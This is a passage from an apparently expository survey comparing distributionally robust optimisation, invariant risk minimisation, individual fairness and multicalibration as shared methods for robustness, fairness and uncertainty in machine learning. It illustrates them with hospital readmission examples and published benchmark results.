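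The table condenses their comparison. The row on equalized odds comes from the final version of the paper, titled *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*.

| What training controls across values of e | Method when e is an environment | Method or criterion when e is a demographic group |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss, kept equal | Risk extrapolation | Equal average loss for every group |
| Largest average loss, e known | Group distributionally robust optimisation | Left empty |
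| Largest average loss, e unknown | Distributionally robust optimisation | Fairness without demographics |
| Outcome rate among cases with the same features or score, kept equal | Invariant risk minimisation | Group sufficiency |
| Predictions among cases with the same outcome, kept equal | Conditionally invariant representations | Equalized odds |
| Gap between prediction and outcome at each score | Left empty | Multicalibration |

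Creager and colleagues left cells in their table empty to suggest future work, but fairness research had borrowed from domain adaptation before then. The first methods for learning fair representations of data took their penalties from that field, where researchers were already making predictions statistically independent of the domain. When the domains are demographic groups, this independence is called demographic parity.

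### Training for the worst-off group

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) means training for the worst distribution in a set. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied the version for known groups, group DRO. Their set contains every possible mixture of the groups. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the groups' losses, so it can never exceed the loss of the worst group, and the problem reduces to

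minimise over f the maximum, over groups g, of the expected loss of f in group g

In a hypothetical hospital, a readmission model is wrong for 3% of patients in a large group, which makes up 95% of all patients, and for 43% of those in a small group. Its average error is 0.95 × 3% + 0.05 × 43% = 5%. A second model is wrong for 8% of the large group and 15% of the small one. Its average error is higher, at 0.95 × 8% + 0.05 × 15% = 8.35%, but its worst-group error is 15% rather than 43%, so group DRO would select it. Among 10,000 patients, the second model makes 140 fewer errors in the small group and 475 more in the large one.

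This arithmetic is the same whether the small group is a racial minority or the patients of a rural clinic, but the reasons for accepting the extra errors differ. Robustness and fairness research can therefore share a training objective but have different goals. With the clinic, the hospital accepts the extra errors to protect against a change in its mix of patients. The group DRO model has the lower average error only if the clinic's share grows beyond about 15%, so a hospital that expects the share to stay at 5% has little reason to switch. With a racial minority, an error rate of 43% may be unacceptable whatever the future mix.

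To solve the problem, Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At each step it draws a case and raises the weight of that case's group by a factor that grows with the loss. It then rescales all the weights to sum to 1 and adjusts the model in proportion to that group's weight. Training gradually concentrates on the groups where the model does badly.

They tested this on three tasks in which a misleading feature usually appears with the right answer. In Waterbirds, they pasted photographs of birds onto backgrounds, mostly water for waterbirds and land for landbirds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the model tells blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities, and blond men are rare. In MultiNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, and words such as "never" tend to appear in contradictions.

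Group DRO did little at first on two of the three datasets. A large neural network can fit every training case, which leaves no training loss in any group for the algorithm to reduce. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 41.1% with both ordinary training and group DRO. The gains appeared with strong regularization, which limits how closely the network fits its training data. The table gives the main comparison, and its middle column shows a simpler alternative that draws training cases from every group equally often.

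| Worst-group accuracy (average accuracy in brackets) | Ordinary training | Balanced sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% (97.0%) | 88.0% (95.1%) | 91.4% (93.5%) |
| CelebA | 47.8% (94.9%) | 83.3% (92.9%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% (82.8%) | 64.8% (81.2%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |

Balanced sampling, which shows the model rare cases more often, is a much older technique than group DRO. It accounted for more than 85% of the improvement on the two image tasks. On MultiNLI, however, it slightly reduced performance on the worst group, and only group DRO helped.

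Sagawa and colleagues use CelebA to test robustness to a misleading correlation, but a fairness researcher could use the task unchanged. Its four groups combine sex with hair colour, so the accuracies that group DRO tries to raise correspond to the error rates that equalized odds compares between men and women.

Organisations often lack demographic labels. The method of Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, needs only a lower bound on the size of the smallest group. It minimises the worst average loss over all distributions within a certain distance of the data. The distance is large enough to include the distribution of every group of at least the minimum size, so the worst-case loss is an upper bound on the loss of each such group, whoever its members are. In practice, training ignores losses below a threshold and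 penalises the square of any excess above it.

They worried about a feedback loop in which people stop using a product that serves them badly, so the next model has even less data about them. They trained autocomplete systems on tweets in African-American and Standard American English and had 1,000 crowd workers type tweets with them. In simulations based on the workers' answers, DRO raised median satisfaction among users of the minority dialect from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share who would keep using the system from 0.70 to 0.85. Satisfaction fell slightly among users of the majority dialect.

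Hashimoto and colleagues justify the method with John Rawls's difference principle, which favours the arrangement that makes the worst-off group as well off as possible. They list distributional robustness as a separate benefit. But they consider the method unsuitable for loans, criminal justice or admissions, because the people with high losses may not be the groups that have historically suffered discrimination. High losses may also come from corrupted or malicious data rather than a real group. DRO concentrates on such outliers, which classical robust statistics discards.

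### Learning relationships that stay the same

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, start from photographs in which most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. A classifier can succeed by recognising grass, but will then fail on a cow at the beach. Suppose that 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on grass, and 90% in another's. The link between cows and grass varies, while the link between cows and the shape of a cow does not. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features whose link to the outcome stays the same. If Φ(x) stands for the features that the model extracts, IRM requires

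E[y | Φ(x) = h, e] = E[y | Φ(x) = h, e′]

for every value h that occurs in both environments e and e′. It also asks that the features predict well, since a model that ignores its input can satisfy the equation too.

Group DRO would not solve the cow problem. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under standard conditions, a solution that minimises the worst environment's error is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the environments' errors. Grass remains a useful predictor of cows however the two countries are weighted, so the model would still use it.

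The practical version of IRM multiplies the model's output by a number w, fixed at 1, and checks whether a slightly different w would lower the loss in any single environment. Training minimises

Σ over e of [ loss in e + λ × (slope of the loss in e as w changes, at w = 1)² ]

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If a readmission model's scores are too extreme at one hospital, shrinking them would reduce the loss there, so the slope is not zero and the penalty applies.

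Creager and colleagues noticed that when the environments are demographic groups, this penalty pushes the model towards group sufficiency, under which patients with the same score return at the same rate in every group. Calibration within groups also requires that rate to equal the score. Earlier theory on group sufficiency did not extend to neural networks, so this robustness method gave fairness researchers a tool they had lacked.

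Environment inference borrows an idea from fairness researchers, who had already developed ways to search for unknown groups that a model treats badly. The method starts with an ordinary model, then searches for the division of the training data that most strongly violates the IRM equation for that model's output. IRM or group DRO can then treat the parts as environments.

"Environment Inference for Invariant Learning" first tests its method on coloured images of handwritten digits. In the training data, colour predicts the label better than shape does, and in the test data the colours mislead. A quarter of the labels are wrong at random, so a model that classifies by shape alone can reach only 75% accuracy. On the test data, ordinary training reached 13.8%, IRM 65.5%, and environment inference 68.4% without the environment labels that IRM needs. A second test uses US census records altered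 so that race and sex predict income in the training data and the pattern reverses in the test data. Ordinary training reached 31.1% accuracy, a DRO-based fairness method 61.3%, and environment inference 78.8%.

Both tests reverse a strong correlation, which is about the worst situation for ordinary training. Environment inference also works only if the ordinary model has learned the misleading feature. When Creager and colleagues mislabeled fewer than 10% of the digits, the ordinary model learned the shapes and did well, and their method failed. A developer would therefore need some evidence that the ordinary model relies on the wrong feature before using environment inference.

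The guarantees for IRM are also limited. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that invariance across the training environments extends to new ones if the model is linear and the training environments are varied and numerous enough. The number of environments required grows with the number of inputs, although two were often enough in their experiments. They could not prove a similar result for nonlinear models. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) describes a nonlinear model that incurs almost no penalty during training but makes the same predictions as an ordinary model on most cases from a sufficiently different environment.

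Li and Zhang (2024), in *FAIRM*, proved a more direct link between the two properties. For each candidate set of features, their method computes the average product of the features with the outcome and the average square of the features in every training environment. It discards any set for which either average differs between environments, and chooses the most accurate model from what remains. If the training environments are varied enough to expose every set of features that would fail these checks in some new environment, the chosen model has the lowest possible worst-case error over a broad class of distributions. Under a further assumption about the form of the model, it is also calibrated in every environment, and therefore in every demographic group if the groups define the environments.

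FAIRM can provably deliver both robustness and one kind of fairness, but only under demanding conditions. Black patients in Maryland were sicker on average than White patients, so if a model used the number of illnesses each patient had, the average square of that number would probably differ between the two groups. FAIRM would then discard the number, even if each extra illness raised the risk of readmission equally in both groups. Li and Zhang tested the method on synthetic data and images of digits, where this problem may not arise.

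### Similar people and small changes

Individual fairness and adversarial robustness both require that small differences in the input not cause large differences in the output. For individual fairness, Dwork and colleagues require that the outputs for two people differ by no more than the distance between them. Adversarial robustness requires that if x′ is within a small distance ε of x, the outputs for x and x′ differ by less than some δ. *fAux* (2022), which proposes a test for individual fairness, describes the two criteria as nearly identical when written in this form.

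Researchers have used this similarity to transfer methods. *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness* (2019) treats individual fairness as a distributionally robust optimization (DRO) problem. Its training procedure alters users' sensitive attributes to find the population on which the model performs worst, then improves the model on that population. The algorithm comes from adversarial training, in which a network is trained on inputs designed to fool it. In *Individual Fairness Revisited*, Yeom and Fredrikson (2020) adapted randomized smoothing, which averages a model's predictions over random changes to its input, to guarantee individual fairness for neural networks with little loss of usefulness.

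The formulas look similar, but distance means something different in each. In adversarial robustness, it usually measures how far an attacker has altered an input, while in individual fairness it measures how far two people differ in ways that matter to the decision. Two patients with the same illnesses but different races, addresses and insurers may have very different records, yet a hospital might put them at distance zero when it decides which patients to call. The hospital could not derive that judgment from a limit on how far an attacker can alter an input. *fAux* also distinguishes the aims of adversarial testing, which looks for weakness against anomalous inputs, from those of fairness testing, which looks for sensitivity to protected attributes.

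The shared inequality also applies outside robustness and fairness. Dwork and colleagues show that their definition of fairness includes differential privacy, a guarantee that the answer to a database query barely depends on any one person's record. If sharing this inequality were enough to make robustness and fairness one agenda, privacy would belong to that agenda too.

Individual fairness doesn't guarantee group fairness either. Dwork and colleagues prove that it ensures approximate demographic parity between two groups only if the groups are similar, meaning that the members of one can be matched with those of the other at a small average distance. Groups whose health differs would fail this condition if the distance reflects health.

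### Comparisons with ordinary training

These methods did well in the papers that introduced them, but broader comparisons have been less favourable. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2021) compared ordinary training with seven alternatives, including group DRO and IRM, on intensive-care records from four regions and chest X-rays from four sites. None of the alternatives was consistently better than ordinary training on X-rays from a new site. A few did slightly better on the intensive-care records, but only after the researchers had added a strong misleading correlation. When the researchers varied how common the diagnosis was among men and women in the training data, the alternatives could not produce fairer models without losing overall performance.

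Zhang and colleagues report similar findings outside medicine. On DomainBed, a collection of image tests, no method consistently beat ordinary training by a significant margin. In the original tests on WILDS, a benchmark of seven real-world datasets, neither IRM nor a method that aligns features across environments improved on ordinary training. Both were more than ten percentage points less accurate than ordinary training on the WILDS task of finding tumours in tissue images.

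*MEDFAIR* (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2022) is the broadest of these comparisons for fairness. It covers more than 7,000 models trained on ten medical imaging datasets, using ordinary training or one of ten alternatives, including balanced sampling, group DRO and two other domain generalization methods. It measures both the gap between groups and the performance of the worst group. No alternative was significantly better than ordinary training, whether the test data came from the same source as the training data or a different one.

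The methods may still have an effect that MEDFAIR did not detect. Several of its datasets are small, one with only 110 brain scans, and a method could help with one kind of bias without standing out across all ten datasets. Results on Waterbirds and CelebA also show that large gains are possible when the designer knows which feature misleads the model and has labels for it, though a hospital seldom knows this in advance.

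The way researchers choose among trained models explains some of the disagreement. Every method has settings that must be tuned on data. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding from DomainBed that most of the gains on coloured digits vanish if researchers cannot tune on the test environment. Sagawa and colleagues chose their settings by worst-group accuracy on held-out data. Creager and colleagues did the same when they tested environment inference on online comments, where it raised worst-group accuracy from 61.6% to 67.0%. Environment inference needs no group labels in training, but they still used those labels in tuning. Zong and colleagues found that the rule for choosing a model could make a large difference to the worst group, although the choice of algorithm made no significant difference.

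Group DRO can also do worse than ordinary training. Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2021), in *Focus on the Common Good*, point to several datasets where this happened and suggest a cause. They simulated two large groups and one small one, then reversed a random 20% of the training labels in one of the large groups. No model could fit those labels, so that group always had the highest loss, and group DRO trained on it alone. Their alternative, which trains on whichever group's data would most reduce the average loss across all groups, lowered the worst group's test loss from 0.35 to 0.25. Noisy labels are a realistic worry in fairness work. If hospital records are less reliable for poor patients, group DRO might concentrate on fitting the errors in those records.

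Robustness and fairness therefore share a family of methods, which has similar weaknesses in both uses. These similarities support a mathematical connection, but the weaknesses undermine the practical case for a joint agenda, because a hospital cannot count on any of these methods to provide either property.

### Equality and uncertainty

Group DRO can succeed in lowering worst-group error and still leave groups with unequal error rates. In the invented hospital, the new model still errs on 8% of the large group and 15% of the small one. A model that erred on 15% of both would have no fairness gap, but it would score the same under group DRO because its worst-group error is also 15%. Minimising the gap would favour this second model, although it would harm the large group without helping the small one.

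Zong and colleagues cite evidence that large image models usually reach equal performance by getting worse for the better-off group, which philosophers call levelling down. They recommend judging a diagnostic model by its performance on the worst-off group, since one patient's accurate diagnosis takes nothing from another. They consider the gap between groups important when allocating scarce intensive-care beds, where one patient's gain is another's loss. Group DRO fits the goal of improving performance for the worst-off group but can conflict with the goal of narrowing the gap.

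In *Dr. FERMI*, Baharlouei and Razaviyayn (2023) add a separate fairness penalty to the ordinary loss. The penalty measures statistical dependence between the predictions and a protected attribute, and they compute it for the worst distribution near the training data. Robust optimisation here protects a fairness criterion chosen beforehand. They need the penalty because low loss in every environment is not the same thing as fairness.

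Creager and colleagues themselves warn against treating discrimination as only a matter of errors on new distributions. A poor choice of outcome to predict, such as admissions instead of the need for care, may be a problem that no training method can fix.

The shared methods help even less with uncertainty. Some loss functions, such as the Brier score, reward accurate probabilities. Minimising the worst group's loss, however, does not produce prediction sets or a warning that a patient is unlike those in the training data, and the extra weight on some groups can disturb calibration. IRM comes closer, because group sufficiency compares outcome rates among people with the same score. Multicalibration also requires those rates to match the score. Creager and colleagues listed no robustness counterpart for it, but later work found conditions under which it is equivalent to invariance.

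## The case for unity from one statistical condition, multicalibration

Multicalibration is the strongest candidate for a formal condition that robustness, fairness and uncertainty estimation share. It began as a fairness criterion, but it is also a standard for uncertainty estimates because it concerns whether predicted probabilities are correct. Later work proved that it keeps those probabilities correct under some kinds of distribution shift.

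Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) proposed multicalibration in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* because calibration within a few large groups still permits discrimination. For example, a bank can give every applicant from a poor community that community's average chance of repaying a loan. Its scores are then calibrated for the community, but it turns down everyone there, including applicants who would almost certainly have repaid. The bank might have been able to identify these applicants from its own data.

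Multicalibration requires calibration in a large family of groups, which may overlap. For a hospital, the family might include women, patients over 80, patients with diabetes, and women over 80 with diabetes. Let h(x) be 1 if a patient with record x belongs to a given group and 0 if not. A model f is multicalibrated if, for every h in the family and every predicted value v,

E[(Y − f(X)) h(X) | f(X) = v] = 0

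The term Y − f(X) is the error on one patient, and multiplying by h(X) removes everyone outside the group. The errors must therefore average to zero among the group's members with score v, so a share v of those members return. If the only group is the whole population, this is ordinary calibration. In practice, analysts allow deviations up to a small tolerance α.

The family can't contain every possible group, because the model would then have to predict each patient's true risk, and no realistic amount of data would allow that. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore include only groups that a simple computation can identify from the record, such as a small decision tree or a combination of four attributes. This standard is still demanding. If each record has 100 yes-or-no entries, the values of four entries can define about 63 million groups, most of which don't involve race or sex.

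### Finding and correcting the errors

Developers usually achieve multicalibration by correcting an existing model. The standard method is a form of boosting, which builds a good predictor by adding up many small corrections. Ye and Li (2026), in *Multicalibration Boosting*, describe a general version that uses two sets of cases with known outcomes:

1. Audit the current scores by searching the first set for groups and ranges of scores in which the errors do not cancel out.
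2. Measure these violations on the second set and select the largest.
3. If it is within the tolerance, stop.
4. Otherwise, adjust the scores to reduce that violation and return to step 1.

Suppose a readmission model gives 1,000 patients a score of 0.3. In group A, 200 of 500 patients are readmitted, and in group B, 100 of 500 are. Overall, 300 of the 1,000 are readmitted, so the score is calibrated on average. The audit finds that the score is 0.1 too low for A and 0.1 too high for B. The violations are equally large, so the method might raise A's scores to 0.4 in one round and lower B's to 0.2 in the next. A third audit finds nothing to correct, and the method stops.

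Each correction brings the scores closer to the true risks. Moving the scores of half the patients by 0.1 lowers the average squared distance from those risks by 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.005, so the two corrections together lower it by 0.01. The expected squared error on the outcomes falls by the same amount, from 0.21 to 0.20. The distance cannot fall below zero, so the corrections must end. For a simpler version that checks only each group's average, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that the number of corrections is at most proportional to 1/(α²γ), where γ is the smallest group's share of the population.

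For the same reason, meeting this fairness criterion need not reduce accuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that, for any set of models, there is a multicalibrated model whose average squared distance from the true risks is at most 6α greater than that of the best model in the set. Any substantial change the correction makes to a model's predictions improves them.

Ye and Li nevertheless found a trade-off between calibration and expected loss in simulations. Dividing the data into more cells, by group and score range, improved calibration but could slightly increase the squared error, especially when each cell held few cases. Ordinary boosting, which pursues accuracy alone, reached a lower error than multicalibration boosting. This does not contradict the theorem, which compares the corrected model with the one it started from and assumes enough data to estimate each group's rate closely.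 Ye and Li instead compare the corrected model with one trained on the same limited data for accuracy alone. They also found that too many rounds of correction fit noise, so the developer has to choose a stopping point, for example by cross-validation.

Their simulations also show that measuring accuracy cannot replace the audit. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, often had a lower squared error than a linear model but a larger bias within groups.

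In Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' method, the number of cases needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but the running time grows in proportion to the number of groups. They prove that, in general, multicalibration is as hard as weak agnostic learning, the task of finding a rule that does somewhat better than chance on noisy data whenever some simple rule does. Computer scientists consider this very hard in the worst case. Ye and Li's guarantees therefore depend on each audit finding a violation at least some fixed fraction as large as the worst one.

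The required precision has a larger effect on how much data is needed. Hu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Swap Multicalibration of Elicitable Properties*, note that earlier efficient methods needed a sample that grows at least with the tenth power of 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error. At that rate, halving the error takes about a thousand times as many cases. Their own algorithm makes predictions one after another. Ignoring constants, cutting its average squared violation to a tenth takes about 32 times as many predictions, compared with 10,000 times as many for an earlier general method.

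### When the mix of patients changes

Suppose a second hospital uses the uncorrected model, and A makes up 80% of its patients with a score of 0.3. Their true rate of return is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.36, so a score that was right on average at the first hospital is 0.06 too low at the second. The corrected scores, 0.4 for A and 0.2 for B, are right at both hospitals and under any other mix of the two groups, as long as the rate within each group stays the same. The developer can make this correction without data from the second hospital.

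The correction works because a change in the mix is a change in weights. The density ratio w(x) is the frequency of record x in the new population divided by its frequency in the old one. Any average over the new population equals an average over the old one with each case weighted by w(x). Under covariate shift, a model is therefore calibrated in the new population if

E[(Y − f(X)) w(X) | f(X) = v] = 0

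This is the multicalibration equation with w in place of h. In the example, w is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for A and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for B. For the uncorrected score, the weighted average error is 0.5 × 1.6 × 0.1 − 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.06, which is the error at the second hospital. If the equation holds for two groups separately, it also holds for any weighted sum of the two, so a family that contains A and B covers every mixture of them.

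Under multicalibration, fairness and robustness have the same mathematical form. Ye and Li point out that a demographic group is a shifted population in which everyone outside the group has a weight of zero. Checking whether a readmission model is calibrated for Black patients therefore takes the same calculation as checking whether it would be calibrated at a hospital that treated only those patients.

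Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022) applied this correspondence to a problem from statistics in *Universal adaptability*. Researchers often want an average for a target population, such as the rate of a disease, but have data from a source population with a different makeup. The usual remedy, propensity scoring, estimates how likely each kind of person is to belong to the target rather than the source and weights the source data accordingly. It requires a separate estimate for every target. Kim and colleagues instead multicalibrate one model on the source data and average its predictions over each new target. In theory and in tests, this was competitive with propensity scoring tailored to each target. The result covers averages, such as the readmission rate at a new hospital, but not how well the model ranks the patients there.

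The main limit is that the density ratio must lie in the family or near it. Suppose half of group A at the first hospital are over 80 and return at a rate of 0.6, while the rest return at a rate of 0.2. A score of 0.4 is right for A as a whole. At a hospital where three-quarters of A are over 80, the rate is 0.5, and the score is wrong again unless the family also contains the over-80s within A. Ye and Li prove a bound on the error in the new population, and the bound grows with the distance between the true density ratio and the nearest function in the family.

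In the simulations, audits that could only add a constant or a linear correction achieved little on irregular subgroups and shifts, while audits based on decision trees did much better. The bias hardly fell when neither the audit nor the original model could use the variables that defined the groups. A hospital that does not record its patients' languages therefore has little protection if the mix of languages changes.

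*Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) extends the guarantee from calibration to accuracy. The result assumes a family of functions in which multiplying any member by an allowed density ratio gives another member. Wherever the best possible predictor beats a constant prediction by a margin γ, some function in the family must also beat it. A sufficiently multicalibrated model then has an expected squared error within 3γ of the lowest possible under every covariate shift described by the allowed density ratios.

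The theorem requires extreme precision. For a model with ten distinct scores and γ = 0.01, the squared violation must be below about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷, which no hospital could verify. The result also depends heavily on the assumption of a rich family. That assumption forces the model close to the true risk for each kind of patient, and a model that predicted the true risks would remain correct under covariate shift in any case.

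### When the relation to the outcome changes

Under concept shift, patients with the same record return at different rates in different places, and reweighting the records alone cannot reproduce the change. Wu and colleagues therefore let the group functions depend on the outcome as well, writing h(x, y). They pool the data from several environments, such as hospitals, and define one function for each environment e:

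h(x, y) = (frequency of x and y together in e) / (frequency of x and y together in the pooled data)

Weighting the pooled data by this function recovers the data of environment e. Multicalibration for these functions therefore means that patients with score v return at rate v in every hospital. Wu and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to invariance, the goal of invariant risk minimisation, and that a model that nearly satisfies one condition nearly satisfies the other. If the environments are racial groups, the same equation requires calibration within each group.

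They also prove a bound on risk under concept shift. If the family contains the density ratio for every distribution of concern, then no remapping of the model's scores could reduce the expected squared error by more than 2√α on any of those distributions. This bound is weaker than the one for covariate shift because it compares the model only with remapped versions of itself. For example, if every hospital had the same overall readmission rate, a model that gave every patient that rate would satisfy the condition.

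Sometimes no model satisfies the condition. Suppose the records at two hospitals show only whether a patient has heart disease, and half the patients at each hospital have it. Patients without it return at a rate of 10% at both hospitals. Heart patients return at a rate of 30% at the first hospital and 20% at the second, which phones them at home. A model that scores heart patients separately cannot be right at both hospitals. A model that gives everyone the same score cannot be either, because the overall rates are 20% and 15%. This problem cannot arise when groups depend only on the record, because the true risk given the record then satisfies the condition. Wu and colleagues give a starker example, h(x, y) = y, which selects the patients who do return. Calibration within that group would require the model to give each of them a risk of 100%.

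Wu and colleagues show that the more features a model uses, the fewer kinds of concept shift it can withstand. So even when a solution exists, their correction method can produce a model with higher error on the original data than the one it started from. They tested the method on three prediction tasks with real distribution shifts. The table shows results on the new data for models chosen by their average performance on held-out data from the original source.

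| Task | Ordinary training | Best earlier robustness method | Multicalibration | Trained on data from the new source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal income, new occupations (error, lower is better) | 0.487 | 0.455 | 0.428 | 0.332 |
| Poverty from satellite images, new countries (correlation in the worse of urban and rural areas, higher is better) | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Power use of a ship, new times and winds (error, lower is better) | 1.92 | 1.69 | 1.61 | 1.18 |

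Only the income result is clearly outside the margins of error. On that task, the method closed 38% of the gap between ordinary training and a model trained on the new source. On the poverty task, where the margin was 0.07, it did not do detectably better than ordinary training. The method's inventors also ran these tests themselves, and earlier robustness methods looked good in their inventors' tests before broader comparisons found no consistent advantage.

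### Quantiles, coverage and decisions

The condition extends to other kinds of uncertainty estimate if another quantity replaces the error Y − f(X). Suppose a hospital predicts that 90% of patients with features x will go home within q(x) days. The new quantity is 0.1 for each patient who goes home within that time and −0.9 for each patient who stays longer. If it averages zero in a group, exactly 90% of the group went home within the predicted time.

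Coverage within each group matters when the mix of patients changes. If prediction sets contain the true answer for 85% of group A and 95% of group B, and the groups are equally large, overall coverage is 90%. Standard conformal prediction guarantees only this overall rate. At a hospital where A makes up 80% of patients, coverage drops to 87%. Sets with 90% coverage in each group would still have 90% coverage there, as long as the relation between patient records and outcomes stayed the same.

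Ye and Li describe two ways to achieve this, both from earlier work. One makes a single adjustment that adds a constant for each group a patient belongs to. The other also requires the right coverage at each predicted value within each group, and repeatedly corrects the worst combination of group and value. In their simulations, multicalibration brought coverage closer to the intended 90%, and the improvement was larger in under-represented groups. Their bound for covariate shift also holds for coverage, so one theorem applies to a measure of uncertainty, for a family of groups, in populations the developer has not seen.

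Some measures of uncertainty cannot satisfy the condition. Hu and colleagues explain that multicalibration is possible for a quantity only if some loss function has that quantity as its minimiser. The average and the quantiles qualify, but the variance does not. If half the patients are certain to return and the other half are certain not to, the variance of each patient's outcome is zero, so a perfect model predicts zero for everyone. But the variance among all the patients who receive that prediction is 0.25, so even the perfect model is not calibrated. Multicalibration also helps little with epistemic uncertainty. Its guarantees apply only to groups above a minimum size, so it cannot be used to flag a patient whose disease is too rare for an audit.

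Multicalibrated probabilities also work for decisions that weigh errors differently. When a hospital trains a model, it may not know how much worse a missed readmission will be than an unnecessary phone call. If a missed readmission is twice as bad, the hospital should call patients whose risk is above one third. If it is four times as bad, the threshold is one fifth. In the worked example, a hospital that used the uncorrected score of 0.3 with a threshold of one third would call nobody, although patients in group A have a risk of 0.4. The corrected scores lead to the right calls at both thresholds. Computer scientists call a model an omnipredictor if, for each of many loss functions, its output can be converted into decisions nearly as good as those of the best rule in a fixed class. Ye and Li cite a proof that sufficiently multicalibrated models have this property.

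The same example shows that multicalibration does not guarantee equal error rates or demographic parity. With a threshold of one third, the corrected model flags everyone in A and nobody in B, so among patients who do not return, the false-positive rate is 100% in A and zero in B. Both groups had the same score before the correction, and therefore the same error rates, so the correction created the gap. The difference in how often the groups are flagged also violates demographic parity. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues accept this, arguing that unequal error rates do not necessarily indicate discrimination when the groups' true risks differ.

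They also state that multicalibration addresses only discrimination that arises when a model learns from data, not unfairness in the data, such as admission records that understate Black patients' need for care.

### Multicalibration in use

Before adopting multicalibration, a hospital would want to know whether simpler methods are good enough. One such method, isotonic regression, replaces scores with observed rates while preserving the order of the cases, and uses no information about groups. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, reported that it was often competitive with algorithms designed for multicalibration. They also warned that practitioners may have to give up some predictive performance to achieve multicalibration.

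Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) dispute both findings in *MCGRAD*, based on a method they developed at Meta. MCGrad trains a series of decision trees on the features and the model's current score, adds their output to the score, and repeats with the new score. It stops when the loss on held-out data no longer falls, and leaves the original model unchanged if the first round doesn't help. Users name features to protect, such as age and country, instead of groups, because many of Meta's engineers struggled to define groups.

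Tax and colleagues used 11 public datasets to compare methods for correcting a logistic regression. They measured multicalibration error by the strength of the statistical evidence that scores are wrong in the worst group. The table gives the average reduction in this error, first for a few groups named in advance and then for a large set generated automatically from the features.

| | Groups named in advance | Automatically generated groups |
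|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 54% | 56.1% |
| Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm | 36% | 1.4% |
| Isotonic regression | 16% | 9.6% |

These results partly support Hansen and colleagues. On the automatically generated groups, isotonic regression did better than the original multicalibration algorithm, which also made the models about 5% worse at picking out positive cases. The disagreement is mainly about MCGrad, which improved both calibration and predictive performance on average. With 1,000 groups, MCGrad also took only about 20 microseconds per prediction, compared with about 5,000 for the original algorithm. However, the calibration measure is more sensitive on large datasets, because even a tiny miscalibration leaves strong evidence among millions of cases, so a big reduction in the measure may not mean a big change in anyone's score.

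Meta uses MCGrad on hundreds of models, which together make more than a million predictions per second. On one platform, Tax and colleagues ran live comparisons between MCGrad and Platt scaling, a standard correction that fits a single curve to all scores. MCGrad did significantly better on 24 of 27 models, and Meta adopted it for those 24. On another platform, they compared models with and without MCGrad in two periods.

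| | First period (120 models) | Second period (65 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of models with lower log loss | 88.7% | 80.3% |
| Median change in log loss | −1.39% | −0.86% |
| Change in log loss that a tenth of models matched or exceeded | +0.02% | +1.75% |
| Share of models with lower expected calibration error | 86% | 86% |
| Median change in expected calibration error | −53.83% | −58.19% |
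| Change in calibration error that a tenth of models matched or exceeded | +7.56% | +26.23% |

The typical model became much better calibrated and slightly more accurate. Many models on this second platform previously had no calibration step, so a simpler correction might have achieved part of the gain. The production figures do not include results for protected groups, so they are evidence about accuracy and overall calibration more than about fairness.

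Tax and colleagues inspected a sample of the models that got worse and traced most of the damage to engineers' mistakes in setting up the data, including training and test sets that clearly came from different populations. Multicalibration can withstand a change of population only if the density ratio is close to the family and the relation between features and outcome stays the same, and nobody had checked either condition for these models. Tax and colleagues warn that MCGrad may make predictions worse under concept shift, because its safeguard tests each correction only on data like the training data.

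## The causal account, in which the goals share a form and can conflict

Multicalibration protects a model when the mix of patients changes, but much less when the relation between records and outcomes changes. Causal methods address this second problem by modelling how the data came about, which helps predict which relations will last. Some researchers go further and argue that robustness, fairness and other properties of trustworthy models each require stability under some change, and that these requirements can conflict.

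This view builds on a 2023 survey by Liu and colleagues, which traced failures in several areas to one cause, models learning the wrong features. Their main example is similar to the cows on grass: most photographs of sea turtles have a blue background, so a classifier can tell them from tortoises by the blue alone. Liu and colleagues see a similar fault in a model that uses ethnicity to predict salary.

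They reduce many of the remedies to two training formulas. In the first, another model learns to predict a label d from the main model's internal representation of each case, while the main model learns to do its own task well and make d hard to predict. The label can be a source of data or a demographic group, as in Creager and colleagues' comparison. The second formula is adversarial training, which trains the model on cases altered to raise its loss.

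The methods converge, but the diagnosis fits fairness less well than robustness. A blue background is a bad clue for recognizing a turtle because it stops working when someone photographs the turtle in a transport box. But people would object to using ethnicity to predict salary even if it kept predicting salary in every new dataset. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the features people prefer for fairness need not be causal. They also argue that nobody can study trustworthiness without knowing what the people concerned want, and the formulas do not contain that information.

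### Trade-offs as incompatible demands

A causal graph has an arrow from one variable to another if the first directly influences the second. In the turtle example, the animal's body influences both the photograph and the label. The background influences only the photograph, but it correlates with the label because people photographed the animals in their usual habitats. An intervention sets a variable from outside and so removes the arrows into it. If someone pasted the animals onto random backgrounds, the background would no longer predict the label, but the shell still would. The data alone rarely determine the graph. Images and labels, for example, would not show whether the background influenced the label directly.

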